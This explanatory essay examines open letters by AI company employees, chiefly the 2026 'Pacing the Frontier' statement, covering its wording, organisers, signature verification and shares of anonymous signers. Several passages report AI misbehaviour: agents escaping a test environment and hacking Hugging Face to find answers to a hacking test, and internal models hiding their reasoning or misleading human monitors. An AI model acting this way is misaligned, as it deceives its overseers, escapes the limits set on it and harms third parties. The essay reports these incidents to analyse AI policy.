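# Open letters by AI company employees: what signatures reveal about risk warnings and company positions

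## What are employee open letters about AI risk, and how do they differ from other warnings?

An employee open letter about AI risk is a public text in which people who work at AI companies jointly warn about the technology they build or ask someone to act on it. Most signers work at frontier AI companies, also called labs, which train AI systems that are among the most capable of their time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Employees have written open letters about AI since at least 2018, first about military contracts and later about safety law, their own freedom to speak and the speed of AI development.

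On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of rival AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing frontier AI development, which means deliberately controlling its speed and slowing it if necessary. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Their signatures raise the question of whether the statement represents the companies' positions or only the views of some employees.

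Commentators differed on whether to treat the signers' views as their companies' views. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) concluded, "Many of the same firms want brakes", and quoted a retort from the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky: "It is their company. They could just stop." That objection has some force against Amodei, who runs Anthropic, but none against a research engineer who has no power to stop anything. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quoted a policy expert, Peter Wildeford, who moved from what the signers he knew wanted to what "the companies" were looking for. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, distinguished the employees from the companies and reported the companies' own responses: OpenAI and Anthropic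 provided statements, Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply. Meta is the oddest case because, as The Next Web noted, its chief scientist signed on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

### Who is speaking

Much of the confusion clears up once four things have separate names.

- An employee statement is a public text that current staff of one or more companies sign, as distinct from a text that a company issues. *Pacing the Frontier* is one.
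- People who sign or speak in a personal capacity speak for themselves, and give their job and employer only so that readers know who they are. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote on the letter's website that "the world is locked in a deadly race", under a notice that all comments there are personal.
- Institutional endorsement is support that the company itself declares, through its official channels or through someone with authority to speak for it. "We support this petition", Anthropic announced, in a post that the newsletter writer Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduced.
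- A company position is what a company has declared or committed itself to as a body, including in its policies, contracts, filings and lobbying. Anthropic's decision to put off pretraining a new model (the first large stage of training) by at least six weeks, which The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* covered in November 2026, is an example.

These lines sometimes blur, either because a signer can also speak for the company or because the company helped write the text its staff signed. Amodei is an employee of Anthropic like the other signers there, but he is also the person best placed to speak for it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

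A company's signature on an open letter is an institutional endorsement, so there is little question about who is speaking. Four days before the employees' statement, Microsoft led an open letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the letter's signers, including OpenAI, which signed later.

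### Other ways for staff to warn

An open letter is one of several channels a worried employee can use to raise concerns. These channels differ in how much outsiders learn about the employee and about the facts, and in who is supposed to act.

| Channel | Whom outsiders can identify | Evidence disclosed | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Most signers, by name and employer | Usually none beyond a shared judgment | A government, a company or the public |
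| Internal report | Nobody | Possibly a great deal, but it stays inside | Managers, the board or a safety committee |
| Disclosure to a regulator | Often nobody; the agency may know | Documents and specific allegations | An agency with legal powers |
| Court brief | The people who file it | Facts and arguments that bear on one case | A judge |
| Resignation with a public explanation | One person | A personal account, within the limits of any confidentiality agreement | The public and former colleagues |
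| Anonymous talk to reporters | Nobody; the reporter knows | Internal details that readers cannot easily check | The public |

Internal reporting gives the details of a concern to people who can act on it, but to no one else. OpenAI set up a hotline for anonymous concerns in 2024. Disclosure to a regulator shares the same kind of detail outside the company. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, did this in 2021 when she gave internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (she also gave them to reporters). Court briefs require a lawsuit. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal court to hear their views in Elon Musk's case against the company.

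An employee who warns by resigning does so alone, under their own name, and puts their career at stake. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both Anthropic and OpenAI, accused the two companies of putting the race for more powerful models ahead of safety. ABC Color's *Científicos y juristas advierten que Anthropic no es segura* (2026) reports that within days Amodei and other industry leaders were calling for slower development. Coxon's accusation may have prompted those calls, but the timing doesn't establish that it did, since Altman had already talked about slowing down in July.

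Some warnings are addressed to people inside the company, like an internal report, but published like an open letter. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a protest, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the company's own oversight committees.

The sharpest contrast with the July statement is Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November 2026. Mills drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who gave details the July signers had left out. They told her that some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or had produced misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, and that testers had sometimes found it impossible to keep the systems under control. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased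 Models Are Too* summarised these claims. Because the sources were unnamed, readers could not tell how senior they were or what they had seen for themselves. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, described them only as people familiar with the debates inside the two labs, so some may not have worked at either.

Six days later, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Amodei confirmed part of the story, saying that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed its next pretraining run. This supports the claim that people inside the company were worried enough to change plans, but it is much weaker support for the particular claims about deceptive models.

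### A judgment, and rarely a disclosure

In most places, the law defines whistleblowing more narrowly than speaking out. Typically, an employee passes specific information about suspected wrongdoing, often a breach of the law, to a legally recognised recipient. A typical open letter neither discloses such information nor goes to such a recipient. *Pacing the Frontier* named no incident, cited no document and accused nobody of breaking a rule. The alarming facts of that summer had come from the companies themselves. Anthropic had reported in June that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its code, and OpenAI had announced in July that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

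The signatures added new information by showing how many people agreed. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. In game theory, something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. This matters when people share a belief but nobody wants to act on it first. A researcher at OpenAI who privately favours a way to slow down learns from the list that hundreds of people at Anthropic and Google want one too, and so do the executives of all three companies.

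This approach leaves the letters with little specific content, and critics have complained about it. *A Right to Warn*, a June 2024 letter on the freedom of AI workers to voice concerns, was signed by eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found just one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage: some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The signers said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from saying more. That may well be true, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a letter is vague because the evidence is weak or because the contracts are strict.

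### Why outsiders want staff testimony, and why it is hard to read

AI companies' internal models are usually more capable than their public ones, and outsiders cannot test them. Nolan reported that one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Hugging Face's team detected the intrusion, but only people inside OpenAI could connect it to an internal test. Two of the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed had worked on the investigation. "Those of us who work on safety see risks before anyone else", Korbak and colleagues wrote. They had an interest in making that claim, but it is hard to see who would be better placed to notice such risks. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded to the November leaks by asking that the public "hear directly from these employees".

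Staff also see some decisions as they are being made, but not all. Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal AI bill in 2026, and the podcast host Wiblin objected in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the way it did so made it hard even for insiders to push back. An employee who signs a letter may therefore not know what the company's leaders are planning. Another reason Wiblin wants staff to speak up is that companies fear losing employees who conclude they work for "the bad guys". A staff protest can therefore change a company's behaviour even when it tells outsiders nothing new.

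Employee signatures are hard to interpret because the signers own part of the company and are paid by it. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the vast majority of the staff threatened to quit unless he returned. Platformer pointed out that their equity stood to be worth millions of dollars under his leadership. Staff had reasons of both loyalty and money to want him back, and readers can't tell from the number of signatures which mattered more. The sums have since grown. Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of about $1.4 trillion when it went public in November 2026.

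It is less clear whether the signers of a risk warning stand to gain or lose money from it. A slowdown could cut the value of their shares, which would make the warning a statement against interest. But critics suspect that established labs want rules that smaller rivals can't afford, in which case a warning could protect the shares. The Next Web called this "a charge, not a proven motive", which seems right. Coxon addressed the question of financial motive more directly by pledging to donate his equity. Zvi listed the pledge in *AI #195* on the day of Anthropic's stock market debut.

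Depending on an employer also affects who speaks out. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, held back from criticising any company while he worked at Google, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023). The dismissals at OpenAI raised a more serious form of the same worry, with the three researchers warning of a chilling effect on their former colleagues, according to Dent's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (2026). When an employee doesn't sign a letter, the reason could be disagreement, indifference or fear.

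### Staff letters and mixed lists

The Statement on AI Risk of May 2023, which Hinton signed, came only partly from inside the industry, though people often cite it as an insider warning. Its full text is 22 words long and makes one claim, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, Anthropic president Daniela Amodei and many academics also signed it.

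The May text's brevity helped bring such people together. Two months earlier, an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and Altman had criticised it for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The May text was no more nuanced but, as Fortune noted, it did not call for a pause.

A mixed list of this kind is good evidence that concern about extinction had reached both universities and the top of the industry, but poor evidence of what staff thought. Professors are independent but usually haven't seen the unreleased models, chief executives have seen them but may be speaking for their companies, and the total combines both with any ordinary employees who signed. Other lists include former staff. In April 2025, more than 30 experts wrote to two state attorneys general about OpenAI's plan to restructure, and Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI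 employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted nine former employees among them. In *We Will Not Be Divided*, by contrast, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees addressed their own employers. TechRadar covered that letter in *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

| Date | Letter | Addressee | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Google staff letter on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme | Google's chief executive | Cancel the project and pledge never to build warfare technology |
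| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | None named | Treat extinction risk from AI as a global priority |
| June 2024 | *A Right to Warn* | AI companies | Let current and former staff raise concerns without retaliation |
| September 2024 | Letter on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill | Governor of California | Sign the bill |
| April 2025 | Letter on OpenAI's restructuring | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Intervene in the restructuring |
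| Early 2026 | *We Will Not Be Divided* | Google and OpenAI | Resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI use |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | US government | Support an international effort to build tools for pacing |
| October 2026 | Letter from three dismissed OpenAI researchers | OpenAI's oversight bodies | Protect open debate and work with outside experts |

Only the Maven letter, *We Will Not Be Divided* and *Pacing the Frontier* are strictly employee statements. Both current and former staff signed *A Right to Warn* and the SB 1047 letter, and the three researchers had already lost their jobs when they wrote. Former employees can usually speak more freely, but their names are weak evidence of what current lab employees think.

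## How is such a letter written, and who organises it?

*Pacing the Frontier* is seven sentences long, about 160 words, and only the last sentence contains a request. The other six give reasons, and the drafters hedged most of them so carefully that you have to read slowly to see what the signers were agreeing to.

### The text, clause by clause

The letter opens by stating that AI "could help create a dramatically better future", but that this "is not guaranteed". Almost anyone at an AI company could agree with that, whatever they think of the risks.

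The signers then write that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". This would mean that AI systems design and train their successors, with each generation helping to build the next one faster, a process usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). The signers are only reporting the companies' belief here, so an employee who thinks the companies are wrong can still sign. But in the letter's next sentence, they make their own claim, the strongest in the letter, that there is "a real risk" that capabilities will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The letter does not mention extinction, the subject of the 2023 Statement on AI Risk.

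The signers next say that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", a weaker claim than that they do need time. They argue that no company or country will slow down alone because each is under "intense competitive pressure". This is a collective action problem, since a lab might prefer that every lab slow down but still go at full speed to avoid giving a rival the lead. Slowing down together would require technical and governance tools that the signers say the world lacks.

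They don't say what these tools are. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, pointed to early work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. One finding is that someone with enough information about the original run can reproduce a model's internal computations bit for bit. In principle, an inspector could then rerun a sample of a lab's declared work and check that the results matched. Mowshowitz also agreed with the policy analyst Tim Fist that governments should start with transparency, the capacity to monitor labs and better enforcement of export controls on chips.

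The request opens with the phrase "Building on work already underway to monitor frontier model releases", which presents it as the next step in something the government was already doing. As Nolan recounted, the Trump administration had spent the previous two months restricting new models. Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of another. The phrase fits the request a little awkwardly, since automated AI research happens inside the labs, before any release. In a related comment on the site, Brandon Houghton of OpenAI wrote that rules that apply only to public models could push the most advanced capabilities into private systems.

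Finally, the signers ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". This is a limited request. The government could support the effort without leading it, and the signers name no other country that would take part, not even China. The tools would apply to automated AI development, which is only part of what AI companies do. The signers set no deadline, budget or capability threshold.

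### The means to slow down

Signing this text did not mean asking a company to slow down now, as Nolan and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* both pointed out. In her own comment, Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called deliberate pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that the world may never need, but argued that nobody can safely invent it in the middle of a crisis. She therefore wants to build the tools now and decide later whether to use them.

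Retellings often missed this distinction. In Gold's headline, the employees were "calling for a slowdown". Axios came closer with a framework "capable of throttling AI development", and Allwork.Space's *More Than 1,100 Tech Workers Urge U.S. To Back Global Effort* (2026) came closer still with "tools for managing the pace". Even Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who had signed the letter, later described it as "asking the US government to pace AI development" in a social media post reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. To do what Wang described, the government would have to slow the labs down, but it could do what the letter asks through research and diplomacy alone.

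Still, the request isn't neutral about slowing down. Someone certain that a slowdown could never be right would have little reason to want the tools for one, and some signers expect to need them soon.

### How the page presents the signers

The website has four parts: the statement, a counter, a list of signers and a set of personal comments.

The letter shows a signature count in its headline ("A statement from 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies", in one version) and again under the request. The count changes as people sign, so any quoted total needs a date. It was 1,134 on the first day and 1,224 when Mowshowitz wrote the day after. Willison gave 1,324 on 2 August, and Wang gave 1,386 in a later post.

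About four-fifths of the names on Wang's count were there on the first day, and launch-day reports already gave a total of more than 1,100, so the organisers must have collected most signatures before they published anything. That would have fixed the wording early, because changing a sentence after a thousand people have agreed to it means going back to all of them. Most signers probably saw a finished text and could only sign it or decline.

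Prominent signers come first in the list. Visitors see twenty names before they have to click for more, including five Anthropic co-founders and the chief scientists of three companies. The first four signers are from four different companies. In a launch-day copy of the list from *Pacing the Frontier*, names from different companies still alternate much further down, and most of the anonymous signatures are at the end. Anthropic staff supplied 533 of the 1,134 signatures that day (47%) and Meta staff supplied 62 (about 5%), yet Meta staff have three of the top twenty places.

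This order helps a reader see whether anyone senior signed, or whether the support comes from more than one company, but it is a poor guide to the typical signer. Mowshowitz also thought that the organisers had concentrated on recruiting senior people. If so, senior staff are overrepresented in the whole list, and even more so on the first screen.

Signers can explain themselves in comments. Seventy people had left one by the end of the first day, about 6% of those who had signed. The site shows nine comments at first and cuts the longer ones short, which can change the impression they make. The visible part of Song's comment is about AI agents that find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and a reader has to click to see her warning that bad pacing could do more harm than good. The comment by Micah Carroll of OpenAI breaks off just before he raises the possibility of "an indefinite ban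 on AI development", a much stronger demand than the letter's.

### Who organised it

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder. Encode campaigns for AI legislation. Allwork.Space named both groups as supporters of the initiative. It is less clear who had the idea, who wrote the first draft and who approached the chief scientists.

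Some of the work probably happened inside the labs. In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, all of whom had signed the letter. Mowshowitz quoted a commentator who then called the three "central" to several of the company's main safety developments of recent months, including "pacing the frontier". But the commentator was praising them during a dispute and did not say what they had done for the letter.

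Altman's remark that OpenAI had helped with the wording is hard to interpret. SmarterX, an AI education company, cites Bloomberg as quoting him saying "We helped participate in the language on that". "We" could mean executives and lawyers who edited the text, or only employees who commented on a draft. If executives or lawyers edited the letter, it is weaker evidence of what staff would say unprompted. Nate Soares of MIRI said he was sure that "everyone's communications teams fought hard over the particular wording". Altman's remark gives this claim some support in OpenAI's case, but Soares is guessing about Anthropic, Google and Meta.

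The letter came out a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability they were taking. Song cited ExploitGym in her comment as part of her own evaluation work.

The letter was probably already under way before the break-in, which then brought it extra signatures and far more attention. The text does not mention the incident and bases its argument on automated research, which Anthropic had already warned about in June. Only one of the seventy comments on the first day referred to the break-in. In it, Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called the incident "a clear and undeniable warning sign". Others may have kept quiet out of tact, particularly at OpenAI. It also seems unlikely that anyone could start from nothing, agree a text and collect more than 1,100 signatures from rival companies in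 a week.

### Where "pacing" came from

In their October letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues wrote that Wang "coined the term 'pacing'" and that the petition then popularised it. Wang is one of the letter's three authors, so she is making this claim about herself, with the support of two co-authors. They were contesting their dismissals at the time and had good reason to list their achievements. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes their account of why it dismissed them, but that dispute doesn't affect who first used the term.

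People have long spoken of pacing themselves or pacing a race, so Wang can at most have made the word the name of an AI policy. The circumstantial evidence for this is mixed. In March 2026 Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic published an essay on the subject with "restraining AI development" in its title, and in July he linked to it as a statement of his views on "deliberately pacing AI development". That is consistent with the term catching on between spring and summer. But Nolan wrote that Anthropic had argued in its June research that the world lacked the tools to "deliberately pace" the acceleration. If Anthropic used those words in June, the term was already in use at a rival company. However, Nolan was writing the day after the letter appeared, and may have borrowed its phrasing to describe the older work. Wang may well have coined the term, but so far the claim rests on her word and that of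 two friends.

Whoever chose it, the word "pace" helped the letter, because pacing is a matter of degree, unlike a pause, and people can mean different things by it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing the frontier as moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. On that definition, regulators would control when a capability arrives, however fast research moves in the meantime. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote in her comment that slowing down should mean putting more of the research into safety, not doing less research. Nathan Lambert, a guest on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, argued that nobody can even measure the frontier, though he still preferred "pace" to "pause". If he is right about measurement, one of the first tools anyone builds would have to be a way to measure the frontier.

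The phrase soon took on a stronger meaning. Signers of the July letter had agreed only to a request for tools. Less than seven weeks later, on 12 September, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for those tools to be used. Hendrix (2026) replied in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*

### Strong words or many signers

Mowshowitz judged that the letter was on the "Pareto frontier", meaning that the drafters couldn't have made it more forceful without losing signers, or won more signers without weakening it. People generally sign only if they can live with every sentence, so a stronger word costs names and seldom brings in new ones. (It can happen. If a letter is mild enough, the most worried people may decide that it isn't worth signing.)

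Some signers' comments partly support this. Vie McCoy of OpenAI called it the first letter of its kind that seemed "meaningfully reasonable", and added, "I'm not in favor of stopping". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Neither seems likely to have signed a demand for an immediate halt. To judge whether the drafters found the best possible balance, one would need to see the earlier drafts and hear from the people who refused to sign.

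Drafters can soften the reasons, the request, or both. The 2023 Statement on AI Risk made an alarming claim but contained no request to anyone in particular. In July 2026, the drafters gave milder reasons and made a specific request to a named government.

Soares wanted stronger wording throughout. He called the statement "decent by the standards of 2024", welcomed its clarity about automated research, and complained that most of the rest was deliberately soft. Mowshowitz published Soares's criticism and answered it clause by clause.

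| Wording | Soares's objection | Mowshowitz's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A better future is "not guaranteed" | Experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90%+ chance of destroying civilisation; engineers would close a bridge over such a dispute | Agrees that this is the softest sentence, and regrets it |
| "To realize AI's potential" | Assumes that AI is a good thing in need of a little extra care | Too harsh, though he would have preferred "potential upside" |
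| "address emerging risks" | Readers will think of models that hack companies, while signers may mean machines that replace humanity | The ambiguity is deliberate, and right |
| "develop security measures" and "strengthen oversight" | Makes the problem look manageable, when neither would hold back a self-improving superintelligence | Both are necessary, and the signers don't claim that they are sufficient |
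| "Building on work already underway" | Pretends that someone has the situation under control | A pitch to the White House, which ties the request to existing policy |
| "pace" | A weasel word | A good word, because it avoids "pause" |

Soares and Mowshowitz both think the letter understates the danger, but they disagree about what to compare it with. Soares holds the signers to the candour people expect of engineers whose work could kill someone. Mowshowitz compares the letter with others that the same people might actually have signed.

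Soares proposed saying instead that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". He argued that "may need" already protects signers from making a definite claim, so the drafters could use a bolder verb. Mowshowitz preferred this version on its merits but thought that "stop" would have lost many signers. He is probably right, because signers have to consider headlines, and headline writers leave out the hedges. They reported even the mild text as a call for a slowdown, and with "stop" in it they would have reported that staff at every major lab were demanding a halt.

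The soft wording brought in more names but made each signature less informative, a problem that Mowshowitz's reply doesn't resolve. If "emerging risks" can mean either hacking agents or the end of humanity, nobody can tell from a signature which the signer had in mind.

### What a signer is committed to

The organisers of *We Will Not Be Divided*, the February 2026 letter on military use of AI, explained in an FAQ that signers agree only on resisting the military's demands. An engineer who objects to all military work could therefore sign alongside one who objects only to those demands.

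The layout of *Pacing the Frontier* supports a similar reading. The request stands apart from the rest as a quotation, with the signature line directly beneath it and the reasons above. Several signers evidently understood it that way, judging by their comments in the launch-day copy of *Pacing the Frontier*:

- Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know whether automated AI research was "the right or only thing" for the government to pace, which puts the letter's main premise in doubt.
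- Lauren Deason of Meta wanted "much more clarity" about what pacing meant, and supported international cooperation to define it.
- Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI gave "a bit of a conflicted endorsement", because he opposes regulatory capture, where established companies bend rules to their own advantage.
- Danny Sawyer of Google feared that careless pacing could do more harm than good. He signed because he would rather have a planned attempt than an improvised one.

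The signers agree on the request, so The Decoder went too far when it concluded from comments like these that they "don't actually agree with each other". They presumably also found the letter's reasons acceptable, or at least not objectionable enough to keep them from signing, but they may not believe every one. It is accurate to write that 1,134 employees asked Washington to support work on tools for pacing AI, but not that all of them expect AI to escape human control or want a slowdown this year. Some do, and said so in their comments, but 94% of first-day signers left no comment, and their signatures alone don't reveal their reasons.

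## How are signatures checked, and how are signers named?

The organisers of an employee letter need to confirm that each signer works where they claim to, but many signers don't want their employer to know they signed. These aims conflict because the best proof of someone's job is usually a record that also identifies them. The organisers of *We Will Not Be Divided*, the February 2026 letter by Google and OpenAI staff, gave the most detailed account of how they handled this, including their mistakes.

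### The checks behind *We Will Not Be Divided*

The organisers didn't work at Google or OpenAI, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. They couldn't look signers up in a staff directory, so they had to judge whatever signers sent them.

The simplest proof was access to a company email account. Organisers can test this by sending a link to a work address or by letting the signer log in through the company account. Logging in leaves no message in a mailbox the employer controls, although the company may still have a record of the login. Both methods show that someone could get into the account that day, which is good evidence that the account's owner works there, because companies normally close accounts when people leave. But interns and contractors often have company addresses too, and the address alone doesn't confirm a job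 title.

Signers could instead submit a badge or an offer letter for manual review. This helped people who feared that their employer was watching their email, as well as former staff, who could also sign but would have lost their work accounts. But a photo of a badge is easy to fake, especially with AI tools. An offer letter is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that a company once wanted to hire someone, who may have turned the job down or left years ago. An offer letter, unlike a working email account, therefore can't support Engadget's report that all the signers were verified as current employees.

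The organisers then removed duplicates. Comparing names and addresses catches people who signed again because they forgot they already had or because their name hadn't appeared yet. It is less likely to catch someone who signs once by email and once with a badge, under two versions of their name.

The procedure relied on one human reviewer, who could catch things an automatic filter misses, such as a joke name, but had nobody to give a second opinion on a doubtful badge. The organisers deleted anonymous signers' data within 24 hours.

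The organisers reported that someone had signed with a slogan instead of a name, and that they had counted two people twice. They removed the false signature in under ten minutes. The letter eventually had nearly a thousand signers, so these mistakes affected about 0.3% of the list, and ten times as many would hardly change what the letter showed.

However, these were probably the easiest errors to find, since any visitor can see that a slogan isn't a name. An invented engineer with a plausible name might stay on the list until a colleague tried to find them, and a false anonymous signature could stay there permanently.

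### What deletion protects and what it costs

Deleting the records protects anonymous signers even if someone later hacks or sues the organisers, because no records remain to steal, leak or demand in court. It also means signers have to trust the organisers for only a day.

Once the organisers delete an anonymous signer's details, they can't tell whether that person signs again. Suppose a Google engineer signs anonymously, then signs under her own name after the organisers delete her details. She might reasonably assume that the second signature replaces the first, but the organisers have no record to match it to, so they count her twice. The two double counts they reported are therefore a minimum. Deletion also rules out any later audit of the anonymous signatures.

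Organisers could partly fix this by deleting each address but keeping a hash of it, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same address. A second signature from that address would then produce a match. But an employer has a list of its staff's addresses, and could hash them all in seconds and compare the results with a leaked file. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this only while the key stays secret. For a letter that criticises the signers' own employers, deleting everything seems better, because a few double counts do less harm than exposing one employee.

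### Checks on other letters

The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the May 2023 Statement on AI Risk, also relied on work email, and before the launch it built a system that required signers to confirm their address. Some genuine signers never did, so the organisers had to make the confirmation email more eye-catching and tell signers on the form to expect it. A strict check can therefore lose real signatures. The organisers also couldn't always tell whether an address belonged to the person named. This is less of a problem for a staff letter, where every address should use one of a few company domains.

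The Center also published only the names of sufficiently prominent signatories, because it thought this would give the statement more authority. The length of the list therefore depended on the organisers' standards as well as on how many people agreed. A staff letter needs a different rule, because it is partly meant to show what ordinary employees think.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, has two levels of verification. Before publishing any signature, FLI verifies it by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a member of its vetting team review it. It labels signers "verified" only if it has contacted them directly or they have publicly said that they signed. The distinction is useful, but a casual reader may wrongly conclude that nobody checked the unlabelled names.

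In March 2023, FLI published the open letter calling for a six-month pause. Early versions of the list falsely included Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun publicly denied signing. FLI temporarily stopped displaying new signatures so its vetting could catch up. A famous person is likely to hear about a false signature and object, but a junior engineer might never find out.

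The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and strong public support for it. FLI reports 134,015 signatures, too many for a small team to check one by one. The operators of a signing platform for the statement therefore asked signers to help evaluate each other, a method they call crowd verification. Signers look at the details another person has entered and any social media accounts they have linked, and judge whether the person is real.

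The software that combines these judgments draws on a method for estimating trust in networks that gives each person two scores, one for how trustworthy others think they are and one for how reliably they judge others. Someone who vouches for accounts that most people reject gets a lower reliability score, and their later votes count for less. This makes it harder for a few careless or malicious people to distort the result. The method could still fail if a group of fake accounts vouched for one another and honest signers rarely came across them.

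Crowd verification suits a petition open to everybody, where checkers only need to confirm that each signer exists. It would work badly for an employee letter, because a stranger can't tell from a profile whether its owner still works at OpenAI. Colleagues could tell, but asking them would reveal the anonymous signers to people they may be hiding from.

Organisers can also show readers how they checked each name. Researchers can sign the Leiden Declaration through ORCID, a system of permanent identifiers for researchers, or through a one-time email link. According to the signing page, *Sign the Declaration*, signatures made through ORCID get a badge that links to the researcher's public profile. This connects the signature to an established account, but it doesn't necessarily confirm the signer's current employer, because researchers can enter their own jobs on ORCID.

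A letter's claim that all its signatures are verified proves very little. *Open Letter*, a parody of *We Will Not Be Divided*, invites staff of the defence companies Palantir and Anduril to sign. It promises to verify every signature before publication, by work login, email link or badge photo, and lists supposed current employees with senior titles. A reader who missed the disclaimer at the bottom could easily mistake it for a real staff letter.

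### What *Pacing the Frontier* required

The *Pacing the Frontier* website shows the statement, the count and the list of signers, but nothing beside them explains how the organisers confirmed where people worked, so it is unclear what proof they required. They may have used work email, as others did, but that is a guess.

Outsiders can confirm some of the signatures by looking for a public declaration, as FLI does. Anthropic announced that its chief executive, several co-founders and senior staff had signed. Zvi collected posts by others who said they had signed, including Dean Ball and Vie McCoy of OpenAI and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. These declarations cover many of the signatures that made the news but only a small part of the list.

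Most of the other names are probably genuine too. The signers' colleagues can see the list, and so can managers with access to a staff directory. A company embarrassed by the letter would have had good reason to point out an invented employee. Anonymous signatures can't be checked this way, so readers who accept them are relying entirely on the organisers.

The best record of the launch-day list is a plain-text copy of *Pacing the Frontier* that a third party made on 28 July. It contains 1,134 signers, the same total that Stan (2026) gave that evening in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The match suggests that the copy is complete, but it isn't an independent check on the signers, because both totals presumably came from the same website.

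### How many signers were anonymous

Of the 1,134 signers in the copy, 867 gave a name and 267 (23.5%) were anonymous. The anonymous entries still list an employer, so they can be counted by company.

| Employer as listed | Signers | Anonymous | Anonymous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24.0% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 17.6% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35.1% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 17.7% |
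| All others | 18 | 3 | 16.7% |
| Total | 1,134 | 267 | 23.5% |

Google signers were about twice as likely to be anonymous as OpenAI signers. At OpenAI's rate, about 34 Google signers would have been anonymous instead of 67, so a few unusually cautious people can't account for the gap. The Meta figure is less reliable because it is based on only eleven people.

These shares don't seem to be a good measure of how much staff at each company feared their employer. Anthropic publicly supported the letter, yet its signers were more likely to be anonymous than those at Meta, which had not. People may also withhold their names because they dislike publicity or expect abuse online.

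Other staff letters had higher shares of anonymous signers. The Hill reported that six of the thirteen people (46%) who signed *A Right to Warn* in 2024 were anonymous. When *We Will Not Be Divided* had just over 450 signatures, Engadget found that about half were anonymous. Almost 400 of the signers worked at Google. Even if everyone from OpenAI had signed anonymously, more than 40% of the Google signers must have too, a higher share than in *Pacing the Frontier* five months later. This may be because people are more careful when a letter is addressed to their own bosses, though the two lists probably also drew on different parts of Google.

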